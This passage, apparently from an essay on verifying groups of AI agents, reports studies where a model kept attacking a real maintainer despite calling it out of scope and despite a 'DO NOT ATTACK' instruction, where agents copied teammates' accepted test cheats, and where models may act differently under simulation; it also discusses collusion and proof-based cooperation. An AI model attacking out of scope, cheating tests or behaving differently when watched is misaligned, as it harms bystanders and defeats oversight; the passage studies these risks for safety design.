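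Verifiers need to observe what an agent does, because its answers to questions don't reliably predict its behavior. When Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident, they added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With more evidence, Mythos 5 more often answered that an attack would harm someone and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every observed run. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued the attack in three of 25 runs.

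### Copies that fail together

A company can run thousands of copies of one model, and they share its faults, like the two navigation computers that failed together on Ariane 5. Unlike those computers, copies of an AI agent can also influence each other. In Vaid's experiments, 7% of agents running the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna cheated when working alone, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Ten agents voting on unsigned messages can tolerate three faulty members. If each agent cheated independently with probability 0.07, the probability of four or more cheating would be 0.0036. But the probability that at least one of the ten cheats unprompted is 0.52, and if the other nine then see that cheat accepted, the total almost always exceeds three. This makes the risk about 140 times the independent figure.

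The agents did not act independently even when an AI reviewer caught the cheats. It approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. Keeping rejected work out of the shared record would probably be safer than labelling it. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 30% of agents cheated after three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% when they posted warnings. But on another problem, none of 3,055 agents in the networks cheated, so a rate of spread measured on one task may not apply to another.

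A mixture of models offers some protection. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so which model resists copying depends on the setting.

A budget for deviating AI agents should count model versions rather than copies, much as NERC counts the loss of two circuits on the same towers as one event. If every agent runs the same model, even a budget of one deviating model allows all of them to fail, and voting adds no protection. Different models can still fail together by colluding. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict as the main ways in which groups of AI agents go wrong.

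### Agents that read each other's code

Unlike people, programs can show each other exactly how they make decisions. Game theorists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate.

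If two programs each cooperate exactly when they find a proof that the other will, both cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which states that if one can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", one can prove P itself. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P is provable, both programs find the proof and cooperate, so P is true. That reasoning is itself provable, so by Löb's theorem P is provable, and both programs cooperate.

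A rule that looks friendlier has the opposite result. *Cooperative and Uncooperative Institution Designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. If P is now the statement that both defect, the same argument shows that two such programs defect against each other. A verifier therefore has to analyse the two programs together, rather than approve each one separately because its rule looks harmless.

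A proof about how the other agent will behave replaces the assumption about it, so the verifier needs neither a worst case nor a fitted rate. Nobody can yet produce such a proof for everything a large language model might do. Omohundro suggests letting the language model write a small control program and requiring it to supply a proof that the program is safe. The other agents then need to read only that program, provided they can confirm that it is the one running.

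Running the other agent's code is easier than proving things about it, and it works for language models too. Two programs that simulate each other could run forever, so in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) each program cooperates without simulating with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. The chain of simulations then ends after 1/ε steps on average, or 20 if ε is 0.05. The method assumes that an agent acts the same way in a simulation as in reality, which AISI's results give reason to doubt for current models.
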